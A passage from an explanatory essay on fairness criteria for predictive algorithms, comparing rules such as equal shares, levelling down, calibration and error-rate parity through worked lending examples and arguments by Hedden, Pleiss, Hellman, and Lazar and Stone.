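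Other rules can divide the improvement unequally and leave a group worse off. Minimax regret, for example, minimises the largest gap between a group's error and the lowest error that group could have. For age in North Dakota, it achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, who would have been better off if the model had predicted the average for everyone. With equal shares, each group got 57%. Han and colleagues don't claim their rule is best everywhere, and they advise choosing a rule based on which properties matter.

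But equal shares takes the available data as given. In the extreme lending example, the lender knows nothing that separates the members of B, so no improvement is achievable and the share is undefined. Han and colleagues assume that some improvement is possible in every group. In the milder example, B's scores are already as good as the lender's data allows, so the rule requires no change. A lender could therefore satisfy it while keeping much worse records on B than on A.

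### Making predictions worse to make them equal

If the firm can use a different value of c for each group, it no longer has to compromise. Setting c to 3 in A and 1 in B gives errors of 1 and 9, the lowest possible in each group. This choice is best for both total error and equal shares. But to make the errors equal, the firm would have to raise A's error to 9, for example by lowering c in A to about 0.17. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it makes A worse off without helping B.

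The aim of protecting the worst-off group permits levelling down but doesn't require it. Only the larger error counts, which is 9 in B, so an error of 1 in A and an error of 9 in A satisfy the aim equally well. A tie-break can fix this. Once the worst-off group's error is as low as possible, the firm should minimise the other group's.

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, work out when someone who cares about both accuracy and equality could want to level down. Their fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the pairs of group errors for which no other algorithm could reduce group A's error, group B's error or the gap between them without increasing another of the three.

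Liang and colleagues call inputs group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both groups' best algorithms, and group-balanced otherwise. The frontier can include raising both groups' errors to narrow the gap only if the inputs are group-skewed. Our income example is skewed towards A, because even at c = 1, the best value for B, the errors are 5 in A and 9 in B. The frontier therefore runs from c = 3 down to c = 0, and as c falls from 1 to 0, both errors rise while the gap closes.

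Liang and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should want more equality when it leaves everyone worse off, but some people apparently do. They cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects chose payoffs that were more equal but lower for everyone.

One of their results applies when knowing a person's group adds nothing to the prediction, as with a score that is calibrated in both groups. A lender that bases its decisions only on such a score can narrow the gap in errors only by making more errors in both groups, or only in A if the two groups never receive the same scores. The lender cannot reduce B's errors by making more errors in A, so it needs new information to reduce them.

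They also consider a regulator who can't choose the algorithm but can remove or blur its inputs. If the algorithm may use group membership, removing another useful input is never the regulator's best choice, because blurring it selectively would do better. If the algorithm may not use group membership, as with race now in US college admissions, some regulators could do best by removing an input such as test scores.

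#### Withholding scores by lottery

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for making a risk score less accurate for the better-predicted group while keeping it calibrated. A lender using it replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's average score, choosing just enough people to equalise one kind of error between the groups.

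In the milder lending example, people who repay have an average score of 0.6 in A and 0.58 in B. To close this gap, the lender gives a score of 0.5 to one in five members of A, regardless of what it knows about them. The average for A's repayers becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58, and the information content falls from 0.20 to 0.16, the same as in B. With a cutoff of 0.75, A now gets about 20 loans instead of 25, and B still gets none. The true positive rate is therefore 0.32 in A and 0 in B, even though repayers in both groups have the same average score.

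Pleiss and colleagues prove that if B's scores can't be improved, no other method achieves the same equality with fewer errors while keeping the scores calibrated. But they themselves object that the method makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and that it randomly treats members of the same group differently.

When the researchers tested their method on income data, equalising one error rate between men and women widened the gap in the other. The method couldn't work on the COMPAS data. It required Black and white non-reoffenders to have the same average score, but even giving every white defendant the same score would not have raised the average for white non-reoffenders enough. The researchers conclude that improving the predictions for Black defendants with more data or better features would be more useful.

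### Is a calibrated score fair to the group?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that unequal error rates needn't be unfair. In his example, each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and then goes at random to room A or room B. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if that score is above 0.5.

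Suppose room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. Ten coins land heads in each room. A predictor that relies on these labels has a false positive rate of 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and it misses 10% of the heads in A and 40% in B. Yet it ignores which room a coin is in, and no other predictor could do better. Of the eleven statistical criteria of fairness that Hedden considers, this predictor violates all except calibration within groups.

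This is a strong argument, since one clear counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary. Hedden also has a positive reason to require calibration. If the same score corresponded to different probabilities in different groups, anyone using it would have to interpret it according to a person's group.

The coins in room B are harder to predict only because of chance. The information content is 0.375 in room A and 0.04 in room B, but the information loss is zero in both because every score equals the true risk. To make the case more like lending, suppose both rooms have room A's mix of coins, but the labels in room B are smudged, so the predictor gives everyone there a score of 0.5. The predictor is still calibrated, but a person with a 0.75 coin gets a lower score in room B than in room A. If high scores bring a reward, that person loses it because of the room they are in.

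Hedden can accept this, because he thinks that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness and that the other criteria may still provide evidence of unfairness. He also concedes that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar distributions of risk. If so, a large difference in the spread of their scores suggests that the predictor has lost information about one of them.

Some philosophers doubt that fairness requires calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration is enough to make a decision unfairly biased. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, describe one case where unequal calibration is unfair and another where it isn't, because the scores affect people's interests differently.

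Calibration also ensures that a score means the same thing only across the groups someone has checked. In the milder lending example, a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of repayment for B as a whole, but 80% for members who always paid their rent on time and 60% for the rest. The reliable tenants could complain that the score underestimates their chance of repayment, even though it is calibrated for B.

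#### Errors as evidence

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman puts more weight on errors. According to Hedden, her 2020 article compares groups by the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which is the share of people with the outcome whom the predictor misses. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* points out that a false positive harms a defendant while a false negative helps, because a low score makes bail more likely. A court that errs toward caution with one group and leniency with another seems to care less about the first group's interests. Hellman regards an unequal ratio as possible evidence of unfairness, not as proof.

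The milder lending example supports her caution. With a cutoff of 0.65, the ratio is 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 in A and 0.3/0.3 = 1 in B. With a cutoff of 0.35, it is 6 in A and still 1 in B. The lender uses the same cutoff for both groups, so it weighs defaults against missed borrowers the same way for everyone. The ratios differ because its scores for B are less informative. An unequal ratio is a good reason to investigate, but an auditor who checked only a cutoff of 0.55, where both ratios are 1, would miss the problem.

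#### Wronging people by predicting them badly

Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that predictions themselves can be unjust. They think a model can be morally criticized for performing worse for a systematically disadvantaged group, whatever decisions follow from its predictions. They oppose both "maximalists", who would build just societies instead of worrying about abstract criteria for algorithms, and "minimalists", who would have engineers care only about a model's performance and leave social harms to policymakers.

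They connect their view to the idea that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. Hedden mentions an example philosophers use to support this. In 1995, the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club when a woman mistook him for staff and asked him to fetch her coat. Even if most of the Black men at the club had been staff, she would have wronged him by treating him as a typical case. A lender that gives everyone in group B a score of 0.5 also treats each person as a typical member of the group, even though the score is calibrated.

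Hedden's coin example doesn't refute this view, because the people in room B aren't a disadvantaged group. Levelling down is a harder problem for it. If unequal performance were wrong in itself, the lender could correct the wrong by withholding information about A, even though this would leave nobody in B better off. And if B's outcomes depend more on chance, withholding that information may be the only way to make performance equal.

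But Lazar and Stone say only that unequal performance can be grounds for criticism, so they can still ask why it is unequal. Their view is most convincing when the lender could have made better predictions for B at a reasonable cost and didn't try. B's members then have a complaint about the lender's neglect, and making A's scores worse wouldn't address it.

If nobody could have predicted group B's outcomes better, its good borrowers still go without loans, but the remedy has to be something other than changing the score. Hedden suggests changing the cutoffs or the background conditions of society. He compares this to a city that introduces a congestion charge and cuts income tax for low earners, instead of complicating the charge with exemptions.

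In the extreme lending example, changing the cutoff can't separate B's good borrowers from those who will default, but a government could guarantee part of each loan. The lender gains $3 when a loan is repaid and loses $7 when it isn't, so it would break even on B if the government covered $4 of each loss. The guarantee would cost $200 in total. The 50 good borrowers in B would get loans, but so would the 50 who will default, and the loans could leave those 50 worse off.
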